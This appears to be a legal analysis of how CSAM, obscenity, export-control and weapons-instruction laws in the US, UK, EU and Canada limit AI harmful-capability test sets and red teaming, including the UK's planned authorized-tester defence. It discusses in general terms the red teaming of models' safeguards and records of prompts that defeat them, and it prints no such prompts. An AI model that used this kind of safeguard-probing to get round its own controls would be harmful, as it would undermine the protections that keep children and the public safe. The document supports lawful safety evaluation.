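# How criminal and export law limits test sets for dangerous AI capabilities

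## What a test set contains and which laws reach it

A harmful-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can produce dangerous or illegal content or give dangerous help. Testers may want to know whether an image generator will make child sexual abuse material (CSAM, which covers both recordings of real abuse and AI-generated images), or whether a chatbot can guide someone through building a weapon. They send the model requests and judge its replies. The test set consists of the requests, the reference answers and rules for judging replies, and the stored replies. Some of these are illegal to make, keep or send.

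Legislatures wrote most of these laws before the current generation of AI, to stop abusers, bomb makers and foreign weapons programs, and few included an exception for safety researchers. Researchers can usually test a chatbot's knowledge of weapons lawfully if they are careful about who sees what. The law restricts tests of image generators more tightly. In the United States, the most direct test is illegal. The United Kingdom created a power in 2026 to give authorized testers a legal defense.

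### Why developers and governments test

A developer about to release a model wants to know what a malicious user could get out of it. A fixed set of questions, or benchmark, lets the developer compare each new version with the last and check whether a new safeguard has worked. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) set out to measure "uplift", which is how much better a model performs on a set of tasks than another source of information, such as a search engine. A model that accurately repeats what is already on the open web gives little uplift, unless it finds and combines the facts much faster than a person could. They therefore look for prompts that draw accurate, detailed answers that ordinary search cannot supply. This is sound measurement, but the better a test set meets this standard, the more likely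 its answers are to contain information that some law restricts.

Several legislatures now require the largest developers to look for dangerous capabilities. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, applies in full to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 floating-point operations (the individual arithmetic steps in training) and have annual revenue above $500 million. According to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, these companies must assess and mitigate the risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, serious crimes that an AI system commits on its own, or loss of control over the system. Each company must publish a framework for assessing those risks, and California can fine it up to $1 million per violation for departing from that framework. New York's RAISE Act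 and Illinois's SB 315, which are similar, take effect on January 1, 2027. From 2028, Illinois will also require a yearly outside audit of whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its models are safe.

The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold, 10^25 operations, and the risk assessment it requires includes evaluations. The EU's AI Office has had the power to enforce that requirement since August 2, 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed a Code of Practice that describes how the testing should work. According to METR's summary, the Code says evaluators should have adequate access to the model, including versions with minimal guardrails where security allows, and recommends at least twenty business days of access before release. Developers should also bring in independent outside evaluators for most new frontier models. Outside evaluation adds credibility,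 but it requires a second organization, perhaps with staff of several nationalities, to handle the questions, answers or results.

Elsewhere testing is voluntary. The United Kingdom has no equivalent statute, and its AI Security Institute tests models only with companies' consent, as *Simple summary of AI safety laws* explains. In the United States, President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. The order also provides for a framework through which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and it disclaims mandatory licensing. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, objected that the White House intends to keep this framework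 secret, so developers cannot predict whether their models will fall under review.

Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, also signed a White House accord in September 2026, promising to monitor their models' capabilities and accept independent audits. The White House announced no means of enforcement, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach ‘morally binding’ safety commitments*. The companies have since agreed to hire auditors by December 31, 2026, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

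The risks that METR lists for the American state laws and the European Code do not include CSAM. The EU addresses it separately in an amendment to the AI Act (final text in Council of the European Union, 2026), which bans putting an AI system on the market if its purpose is to generate CSAM. The ban also covers a system that lacks adequate safeguards and generates CSAM foreseeably, reproducibly and without significant technical modification. It has applied since December 2, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*.

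The amendment does not expressly require testing. Under its recitals, however, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the generation of such material. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that recitals are not binding by themselves but guide courts and regulators in interpreting the articles. A provider will find it hard to demonstrate prevention without testing, and the obvious test is a crime in many places. The recitals accept red teaming and evaluation as legitimate uses of a system where national law supplies a "without right" defense, so how freely a provider can test can vary between member states.

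### The parts of a test set and the work on it

No standard template for a test set exists. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards agency NIST, says that consistent practices for AI evaluation "are only beginning to emerge". Still, most test sets have the same five parts.

**Prompts** are the exact words, and sometimes images, that testers give the model. To write theirs, Ackerman and colleagues divide a biological attack into broad categories of activity, then into elements and specific tasks. They then list the queries an attacker might have at each task and turn each query into one or more prompts. They use this structure because a long list of unconnected questions can mislead. A model might fail three quarters of the questions and still answer the rest well enough to give fairly complete instructions for one dangerous task. The structure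 makes results easier to interpret, but it also gives the test set an ordered outline of an attack.

Testers compare replies with **reference answers**. In a multiple-choice test the reference answer is only a letter, though the option behind that letter states a fact. One well-known set of this type, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, has 1,273 questions on biosecurity. For open questions, an expert writes out a good answer or lists the points that a competent answer must contain. A person or a program then scores each reply against the reference answer using **grading rules**. A detailed rule for a technical question can disclose as much as the answer, since it has to specify which errors would make a procedure fail.

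**Model outputs** are the model's replies, which may be text, images, audio or computer code. They do not exist until the test runs, so a lawyer can review the prompts in advance but not the outputs. **Logs** record what happened, usually the prompt, the full output, the time and the settings. A tester who deletes an output may still hold a copy in an overlooked log or backup.

Work on a test set involves seven acts: writing, collecting, running, grading, storing, sharing and publishing. Collecting means taking in material that already exists, such as a user's harmful request or a passage from a technical manual. Sharing means giving the set to chosen people, who may be in the next room, and publishing means making it available to everyone. The law applies to particular acts on particular parts of the set. For example, it may be lawful to write and store a paragraph but unlawful to email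 it to a colleague abroad.

Testers can also use red teaming, in which people or programs try to make a system misbehave, as an adversary would. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government bodies that work on AI testing, describes red teaming as adversarial probing to identify vulnerabilities and excludes it from its guidance on benchmark evaluations. A red teamer adapts each prompt to the previous output, so the prompts and outputs don't exist beforehand, which makes advance legal review even harder than for a fixed test set.

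Testing also differs for open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers that determine a model's behavior) anyone can download, run and modify. Outside testers can examine these models without the developer's permission, but offenders can also retrain them in private, where the developer cannot block requests or see the outputs. Testers may therefore learn little about the versions in circulation by testing the original release.

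Where the direct test would be illegal or too dangerous, testers use a proxy test, a lawful test of something similar. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested whether an image model could combine two concepts that appeared only separately in its training data, as a model might combine children with adult pornography. They trained models on pictures of people with a certain hair color and pictures of people in eyeglasses, then checked whether the models could produce the combination. The experiment was harmless and informative about the mechanism, but it could not show whether any particular commercial product will generate CSAM.

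Two more terms come from child protection. Hash matching recognizes a known file by a digital fingerprint, or hash, without anyone looking at the file. AI developers can get fingerprints of known CSAM and use them to clean training data. The method only works on files that someone has already catalogued, so it is of little use for newly generated images. A reporting hotline is a body that may lawfully receive and handle CSAM, such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States or the Internet Watch Foundation in the United Kingdom. According to Kale and colleagues, who write mainly about American law, hotlines are allowed to hold the material but not to generate it with a model. Police are allowed to do both, but may lack the money or technical skill to assess AI systems.

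### Three kinds of legal restriction

The laws that apply to test sets restrict information in three ways, which differ in what a tester must prove or arrange to comply.

A rule of **banned content** makes material illegal in almost anyone's hands, and the main case is CSAM. If a tester at an American company prompts an image generator to find out whether it will depict the abuse of a child, and it does, the tester has committed a crime by making the picture. A research purpose does not by itself excuse it. No security clearance gives an AI developer lawful access to CSAM. Kale and colleagues contrast it with government secrets, which people with the right clearance may read, and with medical records, which are confidential but lawful to hold.

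Under a rule of **restricted recipients**, it is lawful to hold the information, but only certain people may receive it. Export control is one such rule. It requires a license to send certain goods, software or information to foreign countries or people. An engineer in California may write a reference answer about making a missile component and show it to an American colleague, but showing it to a foreign colleague in the same office can count as an export and need a license. Secrecy law also restricts recipients, usually to people with clearance and a need to know.

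Under a rule of **intent or knowledge**, whether passing on information is a crime depends on what the speaker wants or knows. A chemist may explain to a class why certain compounds explode, but American federal law makes it a crime to give the same explanation to someone the chemist knows means to use it in a bombing. An honest tester is in a much better position, since testing is not a criminal purpose. However, Ackerman and colleagues note that prompts which would help an unskilled attacker may be identical to those of a harmless beginner. The evidence of purpose therefore has to come from who commissioned the test, who received the results and what the tester knew about them. British terrorism law can also criminalize merely collecting or keeping some information, subject to a defense of reasonable excuse.

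The table shows how the three kinds of restriction usually apply to the parts and acts, though each body of law has exceptions.

| Part and acts | Banned content (CSAM) | Restricted recipients (export control, secrecy) | Intent or knowledge (weapons instruction) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts: write, collect | Words alone are seldom CSAM; a picture that serves as a prompt can be | A problem if the question itself discloses restricted information | Low risk, since most questions teach little |
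| Reference answers and grading rules: write, collect | A sample image would itself be CSAM, so testers cannot keep one | Often the most sensitive part, because a correct expert answer may need a license or clearance to pass on | Lawful to write for an honest test; in the UK, collecting can carry risk |
| Model outputs: run, grade | Running the direct test creates the illegal image | Depends on who reads the output, including graders | Depends on why the tester wants the output and who gets it |
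| Outputs and logs: store | Each saved copy is a further problem | Depends on who can open the files and where the servers stand | Usually lawful in the US; in the UK, keeping can carry risk |
| Whole set: share, publish | Sending a copy is a crime, with narrow exceptions such as reports to a hotline | Sending it abroad, or showing it to a foreign colleague at home, may need a license | The act that the offense chiefly covers; lawful without the guilty intent or knowledge |

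More than one column can apply to the same item. A reference answer on nuclear weapons may be secret, subject to export control and criminal to give to a would-be attacker, and complying with one of these rules does not satisfy the others. Access controls and licenses can solve problems with who receives the material, and good records help to show an honest purpose, but none of these makes it lawful to run a test whose output is CSAM.

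## Child sexual abuse material: what testers may not make, keep or send

A tester who asks an image generator for CSAM can commit several crimes with one request, because making an image, receiving it, saving it and sending it to a colleague are separate acts. Most of the relevant US federal offenses are in sections 2252A and 1466A of Title 18 of the U.S. Code. The law of England and Wales covers more images and more acts. Neither jurisdiction yet gives testers a working exemption, though the UK government is setting up a technology testing defence.

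### Which images US federal law covers

Federal statutes use the older term "child pornography". Section 2256(8), in the U.S. Code's *Definitions for chapter*, defines it as a visual depiction of sexually explicit conduct that fits one of three descriptions. Subparagraph (A) covers images whose production involved a real minor, meaning anyone under 18. Subparagraph (B) covers computer-generated images that are "indistinguishable" from an image of a real minor, meaning that an ordinary viewer would conclude that they show an actual child. Drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings fall outside that test. Subparagraph (C) covers images created or altered so that an identifiable child appears to take part. Prosecutors don't have to prove who the child is, only that the face or some other feature makes the child recognizable as an actual person.

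The definition uses the word "indistinguishable" because the Supreme Court struck down broader wording. The Congressional Research Service's *Child Pornography* recounts that in 1996 Congress extended the definition to images that merely appear to show a minor, even if no child took part in making them. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Court held that extension unconstitutional. Earlier decisions had allowed bans on CSAM because its production abuses a child, and the Court reasoned that a wholly virtual image has no such victim. The government could still ban obscene virtual images, and the challengers had not contested the rule on altered images of identifiable children.

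Congress replied with the PROTECT Act of 2003. It narrowed "appears to be" to "indistinguishable from" and let defendants escape most charges under section 2252A by proving that no actual minor was used to produce the image. It also created section 1466A, which relies on obscenity law. The statutory definition covers photorealistic images whether or not they are obscene, though it is less certain how much of the ban on non-obscene synthetic images would survive a challenge based on *Ashcroft*. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the UK's AI Security Institute and MIT, describes the Act more narrowly, as limiting the ban on synthetic CSAM to obscene images.

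The defense that no minor was used protects testers less than it appears to. Image generators learn from photographs of real people, and Kale and colleagues note that datasets behind popular models have contained CSAM, so it is unclear whether a picture from such a model was "produced using" the children in its training data. The defense is also unavailable for an altered image of an identifiable child, and a tester cannot be sure in advance that a generated face will not be recognizable as a real person's. It is also no defense to a charge under section 1466A.

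That section, the U.S. Code's *Obscene visual representations of the sexual abuse of children*, covers visual depictions "of any kind", including drawings and cartoons, even if the child does not exist. An image qualifies if it shows a minor in sexually explicit conduct and is obscene. It also qualifies if it appears to show a minor in certain graphic acts and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit rejected a constitutional challenge from a man convicted of receiving obscene anime images. His lawyers asked the Supreme Court to review his conviction, which they said rested on a hand-drawn cartoon (Hall and Carpenter, 2026, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*).

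The Supreme Court set out a three-part test for obscenity in *Miller v. California* (1973). The average person, applying community standards, must find that the work as a whole appeals to a prurient interest. The work must also depict sexual conduct in a patently offensive way and, as a whole, lack serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Mai and colleagues point out that applying this test requires judging context, so neither a person who sees only the image nor an automatic filter can determine whether it is obscene.

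The reference to scientific value gives testers their best argument, which is that an image generated in a controlled evaluation is part of a scientific work. A prosecutor would reply that the picture itself has no scientific value, even if the evaluation does. A careful company would not plan its work around the testers' argument, because they would be making it at a criminal trial, after the images existed, and because it would not answer a charge under section 2252A, which has no scientific-value test.

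### Making, receiving, keeping and sending

Section 2252A does not generally criminalize making a synthetic image for one's own use. It does make it a crime to produce an altered image of an identifiable minor with intent to distribute it, punishable by up to 15 years in prison. The charge that best fits a tester is therefore under section 1466A, which makes it a crime to knowingly produce an obscene synthetic image of this kind. A first offense carries 5 to 20 years.

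The word "knowingly" matters for ordinary red teaming. If a tester asks for a picture of a family at the beach and the model unexpectedly returns CSAM, the tester has not knowingly produced it. But once the tester has seen the image, keeping it can be knowing possession, and forwarding it to the engineer who has to fix the fault can be distribution.

Receiving child sexual abuse material carries the same 5-year minimum sentence as distributing it under section 2252A of the U.S. Code. Anyone who tests a model over the internet could be receiving the material, because the image travels from the provider's server to the tester's screen. A prosecutor could treat the same event as production, receipt or possession, and the choice would affect the sentence.

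**Keeping** an image is punishable by up to 10 years in prison for a first offense, or 20 if the image involved a minor who was prepubescent or under 12. The offense also covers knowingly accessing an image with intent to view it, so a tester who looks at outputs in a browser without saving them can still commit it. The definition of a visual depiction includes data "capable of conversion into a visual image", so an encrypted archive of outputs still counts.

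Mai and colleagues ask whether the same wording could cover a model's parameters. A compressed file corresponds exactly to the picture it encodes, whereas a model holds general patterns from which a particular training image may or may not be recoverable. They cite a study in which researchers tried to recover 350,000 of the most heavily duplicated training images and obtained only 109 near copies. This makes it doubtful that an ordinary model counts as a stored image, though a small add-on trained on a few pictures of one child might count as one. It is still unclear whether a tester may lawfully hold an open-weight model that may have learned from CSAM.

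**Sending** includes private transfers as well as publication. Mailing, transporting or distributing such an image by computer is an offense, so a tester cannot pass these outputs to another grader, an outside auditor or the model's developer. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 separately criminalizes distributing intimate images of identifiable people, including children.

Even a request that the model refuses carries some risk. Both sections punish attempts, and a prosecutor could argue that someone who requested an obscene image tried to produce one. The tester would answer that the aim was to learn whether the safeguard held, but in a direct test the tester is willing for the image to appear if the safeguard fails. Section 2252A also forbids soliciting "purported material" in a way that reflects a belief that it contains CSAM, even if the material does not exist. Soliciting ordinarily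 means asking another person, so a request to software arguably does not count, though the point is open to dispute. Kale and colleagues state flatly that prompting for AI-generated CSAM is illegal in the United States. That is sound advice, but the statutes do not ban the words of a prompt as such, and the risk comes from what the prompt is meant to obtain.

### *United States v. Anderegg* and possession at home

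A ruling in August 2026 weakened one of these offenses. According to the government, Steven Anderegg, a software engineer, used the image generator Stable Diffusion on his own laptop to make hundreds of photorealistic images of children, and sent some to a minor on Instagram. Meta, which owns Instagram, reported the messages to NCMEC. Prosecutors charged him under section 1466A with producing and distributing obscene images, transferring them to a minor and possessing them. They conceded that the charged images showed no actual child.

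The trial judge dismissed the possession charge and kept the others. On August 25, 2026, the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, upheld that decision. In *United States v. Anderegg*, Judge Lee (2026) relied on three Supreme Court cases. *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) protects a person's right to possess obscene material at home. *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) made an exception for CSAM that depicts actual children. *Ashcroft* rejected arguments for treating virtual images like real ones. Lee wrote that the court had "some concerns about the lines these cases draw" but no power to change them.

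The ruling gives testers little protection. It concerns one man's possession of obscene virtual images in his home, and a company's office or rented server is not a home. It did not hold that he could lawfully make the images, and the production charge stands. It also does not protect images based on a real child. The result is odd for safety researchers, because a private person in Wisconsin may have a constitutional right to keep obscene virtual images at home, but a safety team has no equivalent right to keep them at work to document a fault.

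The Supreme Court could still change the outcome. According to Mealey's *7th Circuit* (2026), a concurring judge agreed that precedent required the result but thought courts would benefit from new guidance because technology has advanced. *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* (Calvert, 2026) also called for clarification on November 10. The government's usual 90 days to seek Supreme Court review ended on November 23, unless it obtained more time or asked the appeals court to rehear the case. As of early December 2026, there is no sign of a petition or a rehearing, so the decision binds federal courts in those three states.

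### The defense for fewer than three images

Section 2252A(d) of the federal law gives people who come across CSAM a defense to a possession charge if they held fewer than three images and acted promptly and in good faith. They must have either taken reasonable steps to destroy each image or reported the matter to a law enforcement agency and given it access to each image. They must not have kept any copy or let anyone else see one. Section 1466A has a matching defense for obscene images.

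This defense can help a tester who was checking something else and got one unexpected image, but it cannot support a planned test. If a model fails on one request in 200, a test of 1,000 prompts will produce about five images, which is already too many. Even if the tester stopped after two, the defense would cover only possession, not production or receipt. It would also be hard for testers to claim good faith in disposing of an image they had set out to obtain.

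The condition on copies conflicts with how evaluations work. To use the defense, a tester must not let anyone else outside law enforcement see the image. But graders need to see an output to judge it, a second grader may need to check the first, and engineers need an example to reproduce the fault. A tester who complies has only a note of the incident and no evidence that others can examine.

### What providers must report and retain

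Companies that run online services also have a duty to report. Under section 2258A, which Counsel Stack's *Reporting requirements of providers* reproduces in its current form, a provider that obtains actual knowledge of an apparent offense involving CSAM must report it to NCMEC's CyberTipline "as soon as reasonably possible". The law does not require providers to search for such material. A company that hosts an image generator online will usually be a provider, but a university laboratory running the same model on its own computer may not be.

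Under the REPORT Act (*Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act*, 2024), providers must preserve the contents of a report for one year, up from 90 days, in a manner consistent with NIST's cybersecurity framework. They may keep the contents longer to reduce the spread of online child sexual exploitation or prevent it. The Act also raised the fines for failing to report. Providers with at least 100 million monthly users now face up to $850,000 for a first failure and $1 million for a later one. Smaller providers face up to $600,000 and $850,000, respectively.

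A company that reports CSAM generated by its model may lawfully preserve only what it put in the report, including the prompt and the image. This permission does not let the company use that material as a test set by sending the prompt to a new version of the model to see whether the fault persists, which would make another image. If a developer's own staff deliberately generated CSAM, the developer would also know of an apparent offense and have no exemption from the duty to report it.

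The Act also gives vendors that NCMEC designates to support certain of its duties limited immunity from civil claims and criminal charges, if they restrict staff access to the material, encrypt it and undergo a yearly security audit. Vendors lose this immunity if they are negligent, engage in misconduct or act for an unrelated purpose. Because the immunity covers only help with NCMEC's own work, it does not allow a vendor to test an AI company's model.

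Kale and colleagues summarize who may do what:

| | General public | AI developers and providers | Reporting hotlines | Law enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can legally access CSAM | No | No* | Yes | Yes |
| Can access hashes of known CSAM | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can train a model on CSAM | No | No* | Yes | Yes |
| Can generate CSAM | No | No | No | Yes |

The asterisks mark narrow exceptions. In some cases a provider may be allowed to convert CSAM found on its own platform into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent an image's features, and use them to train a detector. Hotlines can also give other institutions limited, secure access for work on prevention and detection. The table simplifies the law. For example, it lists "No" for providers' access, even though providers must preserve reported material. The bottom row matters most for testing, because an organization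 can build a good detector with hashes or embeddings, but it can only find out what a new model will generate by prompting it to generate images.

### Images, generators and manuals in England and Wales

English law sets a lower threshold. The Protection of Children Act 1978 prohibits making or distributing an "indecent" photograph or pseudo-photograph of a child under 18. A pseudo-photograph is an image that appears to be a photograph, however it was made, including photorealistic AI output. Mai and colleagues note that indecency extends to erotic poses. Prosecutors do not have to prove obscenity, and English law has no counterpart to the American constitutional cases. Generating an image in London can therefore be a crime even if US federal law might permit it in California. The maximum sentence is 10 years for making such an image and 5 years for simple possession, which is an offense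 under the Criminal Justice Act 1988.

Courts interpret "making" broadly. In *R v Bowden* (1999), the Court of Appeal held that it includes knowingly downloading or printing an image, because each act creates a new copy. This affects testers because the defenses depend on the act charged. Someone accused of possessing or showing an image can try to prove a legitimate reason. The High Court accepted in 2000 that genuine research might be one, but advised courts to treat such claims with skepticism. That defense does not apply to making. A person who made an image has to prove that making it was necessary for preventing, detecting or investigating crime, or for criminal proceedings, or that they fall within the exceptions for the security services and the regulator Ofcom.

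The prevention-of-crime defense may not protect a safety tester. A tester could reasonably argue that it applies, because the test is meant to stop offenders from using the model. But generating the material must be "necessary" for that purpose, and a court might find that the developer could have used other safeguards without generating any. Parliament created a separate defense for authorized testers, which suggests that ministers did not think this one was enough.

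Section 62 of the Coroners and Justice Act 2009 covers images that do not look like photographs, including cartoons, illustrations and obviously computer-generated pictures. It is an offense to possess a "prohibited image" of a child, which must be pornographic, obscene in character and have sexual content of specified kinds. This is a higher threshold than for a photograph. The maximum sentence is 3 years. A test in England that used a cartoon style would therefore carry less legal risk, but some risk would remain.

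The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* extends the law on child sexual abuse (CSA) images to the tools used to make them. Section 72 makes it an offense to make or adapt a thing "for use for creating, or facilitating the creation ...", or to possess, supply or offer to supply such a thing. A "thing" includes a program, electronic information or a service, and the maximum sentence is 5 years. Directors and managers who consent to their company's offense are also liable. The section was not yet in force in the official text as of August 25, 2026.

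Mai and colleagues describe the offense as depending on an intention to create CSAM, not on the tool's capabilities. In its factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the Home Office likewise assures AI developers that the offense targets offenders who optimize models for this purpose. That is a fair reading for someone who makes a general image generator, but the section does not use the word "intention", and it treats possessing a generator differently from making one. The possession offense depends on what somebody made or adapted the tool to do, not on what its present holder wants. A researcher who downloads an offender's modified model to study it would knowingly possess a CSA image-generator.

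The researcher could invoke a defense for acts done to prevent, detect or investigate crime. In this section, that defense does not include the word "necessary". It might cover holding the model, but running the model to produce an image would still be an offense under the 1978 Act unless the stricter defense applied. A red team that modified a general model to see how easily an offender could do so would face the same two questions, one about holding the model and one about producing images with it.

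Proving what a model is for may also be difficult. Mai and colleagues found no prosecutions under generator laws in England and Wales or the United States. They expect early cases to use evidence such as advertising, filenames, saved prompts and where the model was shared. Without such evidence, an expert might measure how readily the model produces abuse images compared with other content, or how much it adds to what its parent model could already do. Both methods may require someone to generate the images, so investigators would need the legal authority that testers lack.

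Section 69 of the Serious Crime Act 2015, the law on "paedophile manuals", makes it an offense to possess an item, including written material, that contains advice or guidance about abusing children sexually. Mai and colleagues treat it as already covering guides to making AI-generated imagery, but the Home Office explains that the original offense excluded pseudo-photographs and prohibited images. Section 75 of the 2026 Act extends the offense to guidance on "creating CSA images", but it also was not in force on August 25, 2026.

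Once it is, a red team's notes could fall within the offense. A file of prompts that have defeated a model's safeguards, with comments on why each worked, is in substance a guide to creating CSA images, even if the model has since been fixed. Having a legitimate reason is a defense under section 69, but the tester has to prove it. Recording only the category of each failure would reduce the legal risk but make the record less useful.

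For CSAM, the comparison by Mai and colleagues comes to this, with the dates and exceptions from the statutes added:

| Act | England and Wales | US federal law | US states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating synthetic images | Illegal | Illegal, mainly if obscene or based on an identifiable child | Illegal in most |
| Possessing them | Illegal | Illegal if obscene, indistinguishable from a real child, or of an identifiable child; *Anderegg* limits this at home | Varies |
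| Distributing them | Illegal | Illegal, with similar limits on content | Illegal in most |
| Making or providing a generator | Offense enacted in 2026, not in force on August 25 | No specific offense | Offense in some |
| Possessing or providing a guide | Offense; AI imagery added in 2026, not in force on August 25 | No specific offense | No specific offense |
| Exemption for testing | Enacted, not yet operating | None | None found |

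American states that regulate generators use different criteria. Texas prohibits developing or distributing an AI system with the sole intent of producing CSAM. Tennessee makes it a crime to knowingly possess, distribute or produce a tool designed for that purpose. Neither law covers a general image generator. Minnesota instead prohibits anyone who controls a website or program from letting users "nudify" an image of an identifiable person, which means altering it to make the person appear naked. A company could violate the Minnesota law without any bad purpose, so it has more need to know what its product can do.

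### Prompts, stories and other text

The federal definition of child pornography and section 1466A both require a visual depiction, so a written prompt is not CSAM, and neither is a story that a chatbot writes in reply. Testers in the United States can therefore test whether a text-only model will produce sexual stories about children, or give advice on grooming, without creating CSAM.

Text can still be obscene, even in a book without pictures, as the Supreme Court held in *Kaplan v. California* (1973). Other federal statutes prohibit sending or selling obscene matter across state lines, and prosecutors still use them. In 2022 the Fifth Circuit upheld most of the convictions of a man who ran a website of written stories about the sexual abuse of children. A short, clinical prompt is unlikely to be obscene, but a long, explicit output might be. The main risk is in circulating such outputs,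 so testers do better to keep them within a small team and out of publications.

In England and Wales, the offenses for indecent photographs and prohibited images do not cover prose. The Obscene Publications Act 1959 does, but it applies to publishing a text rather than writing it, and showing the text to one other person can count as publication. The manual offense covers written advice even if nobody publishes it. A tester there therefore takes less legal risk by writing a prompt that asks for prohibited content than by compiling instructions on how to get it.

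Under section 163.1 of Canada's Criminal Code, child sexual abuse material includes writing that advocates or counsels sexual activity with a person under 18 that would be a crime, and writing whose dominant characteristic is the description of such activity for a sexual purpose. Making, possessing and distributing this material are offenses. A company that copies chatbot logs from its Boston office to its Toronto office could therefore break Canadian law by storing a story that was lawful to store in Boston.

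Canadian law is also more accommodating than American law in one respect. It provides a defense for acts that have a legitimate purpose related to science, medicine, education, art or the administration of justice and do not pose an undue risk of harm to young people. A tester might qualify. The defense applies to images as well as text, but the tester would have to persuade a court that generating the material did not pose an undue risk, which would be harder for photorealistic images than for a few paragraphs of text stored securely.

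OpenAI has said that red teaming its models with even simulated CSAM is illegal. For photorealistic images in the United States, that is nearly correct. The tester would risk charges of producing, receiving and possessing the output, and no research exemption would apply. The claim is slightly too broad because *Ashcroft* protects some virtual images that are neither obscene nor based on a real child. This exception is of little practical use because a tester cannot know before running a prompt whether the resulting image will be protected.

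The statement is much less accurate for text. An American company can ask a chatbot for a prohibited story, record whether it refuses and have a colleague grade the reply, as long as the company controls who receives any obscene output. It can also test whether an image generator's filter blocks a written request, if it sends the request only to the filter.

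## Legal permission to test for child sexual abuse material

A company needs government permission to test directly whether an image generator can produce child sexual abuse material, because good motives are not a reliable defense. The UK Parliament has given ministers the power to grant this permission, but testers cannot use it yet. US federal law contains no such power. Arkansas exempts some testers from its own law but cannot protect them from federal prosecution.

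### How sections 111 and 112 work

Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* allows the Secretary of State (a senior minister, here most likely the Home Secretary) to make regulations that provide defenses for people the minister has authorized. Until those regulations exist and a tester has been authorized, a tester who generates an illegal image has only the narrow defenses that already existed.

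The authorization must be for "technology testing activities", which the Act defines by purpose. One purpose is to investigate whether someone made or adapted a tool to create prohibited material, for example when police find a modified model on a suspect's computer. The other is to test whether people could use a tool to create such material, whatever its maker intended. The second purpose covers ordinary safety tests of general image generators.

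The definition covers activities "in connection with" a test, which should include grading and storing the outputs. But according to the UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*, an earlier version of the power expressly mentioned retaining information. The final version does not, so a careful tester would want the authorization to specify how long each image may be kept.

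Section 112 lists the offenses for which regulations can provide a defense. The table shows those for England and Wales, with examples of what a defense could allow.

| Material | Offenses on the list | What a defense could allow |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs and pseudo-photographs of children | Protection of Children Act 1978, s. 1(1)(a) to (c); Criminal Justice Act 1988, s. 160(1) | Generating a realistic image, showing it to a grader and keeping it |
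| Cartoons and other prohibited images of children | Coroners and Justice Act 2009, s. 62 | Keeping outputs that do not look like photographs |
| CSA image-generators | Sexual Offences Act 2003, s. 46A | Holding an offender's model, or modifying a model to see how easily an offender could |
| Guidance on abusing children | Serious Crime Act 2015, s. 69 | Keeping a chatbot's advice on grooming |
| Obscene publications and indecent messages | Obscene Publications Act 1959, s. 2; Communications Act 2003, s. 127(1) | Sending an obscene story to a second grader |
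| Intimate images of adults | Sexual Offences Act 2003, ss. 66B(1), 66E(1), 66F(1) and (2) | Testing whether a tool will "nudify" a photograph |
| Extreme pornography, and pornographic images of strangulation or suffocation | Criminal Justice and Immigration Act 2008, ss. 63, 67A | Keeping such outputs |

The first row matters most to testers of image generators, because the offense of making an indecent image has no research defense and section 111 lets ministers create one. Section 112 has separate lists for Scotland and Northern Ireland, and ministers can amend all three lists by further regulations. None of the lists includes a weapons or terrorism offense, so the defense will not help anyone who tests a chatbot on explosives.

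Ministers can attach conditions to an authorization, and they can vary, suspend or withdraw it. The Act does not specify the conditions, but the UK Government expects them to be technical. They might include rules on secure premises, who may view an image or when to delete it. The regulations may also provide for fees to recover what the government spends on authorizing and monitoring testers.

Breaching a condition can be made a crime, punishable only by a fine. The government wanted this option in case an authorized tester substantially failed to comply with safety conditions. A tester who went outside the authorization altogether would presumably also lose the defense and could then face the ordinary charge of making an indecent image.

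Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations, but they get no vote on individual authorizations. Under the earlier version of the power, regulations would have had to specify each tester outside the government. Ministers dropped this requirement because the testers may change over time and a slow procedure could interrupt testing. The memorandum describes choosing them as "essentially a contractual or regulatory process". The new arrangement is faster but less open to scrutiny, and the Act does not require ministers to publish a list of the organizations they allow to generate CSAM.

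### What has to happen before anyone can test

Sections 111 and 112 came into force on June 29, 2026, but only the power to make regulations took effect on that date. In November, Mai and colleagues wrote that the defense "has yet to be implemented". Most of them work at the AI Security Institute, a government body that would be an obvious candidate for authorization, so they are likely to know. As of early December 2026, there is no public sign of draft regulations, a consultation or an authorized tester.

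Ministers must first consult the Scottish Ministers and Northern Ireland's Department of Justice about any provisions within the powers of the devolved legislatures. Both Houses of Parliament must then approve the regulations before ministers can authorize anyone. The Act sets no deadline for these steps.

Even when the scheme is running, it will not change the law of other countries. If an authorized tester in London sends prompts to a model on a server in Virginia, the server creates the images in the United States, where the British authorization has no legal force. The American company running the server might have to report the images to NCMEC, and its staff could not lawfully help grade them. Running a copy of the model on computers in the UK would be safer, but if the model is not open-weight, the developer would have to agree to supply the copy.

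### The case made in Parliament

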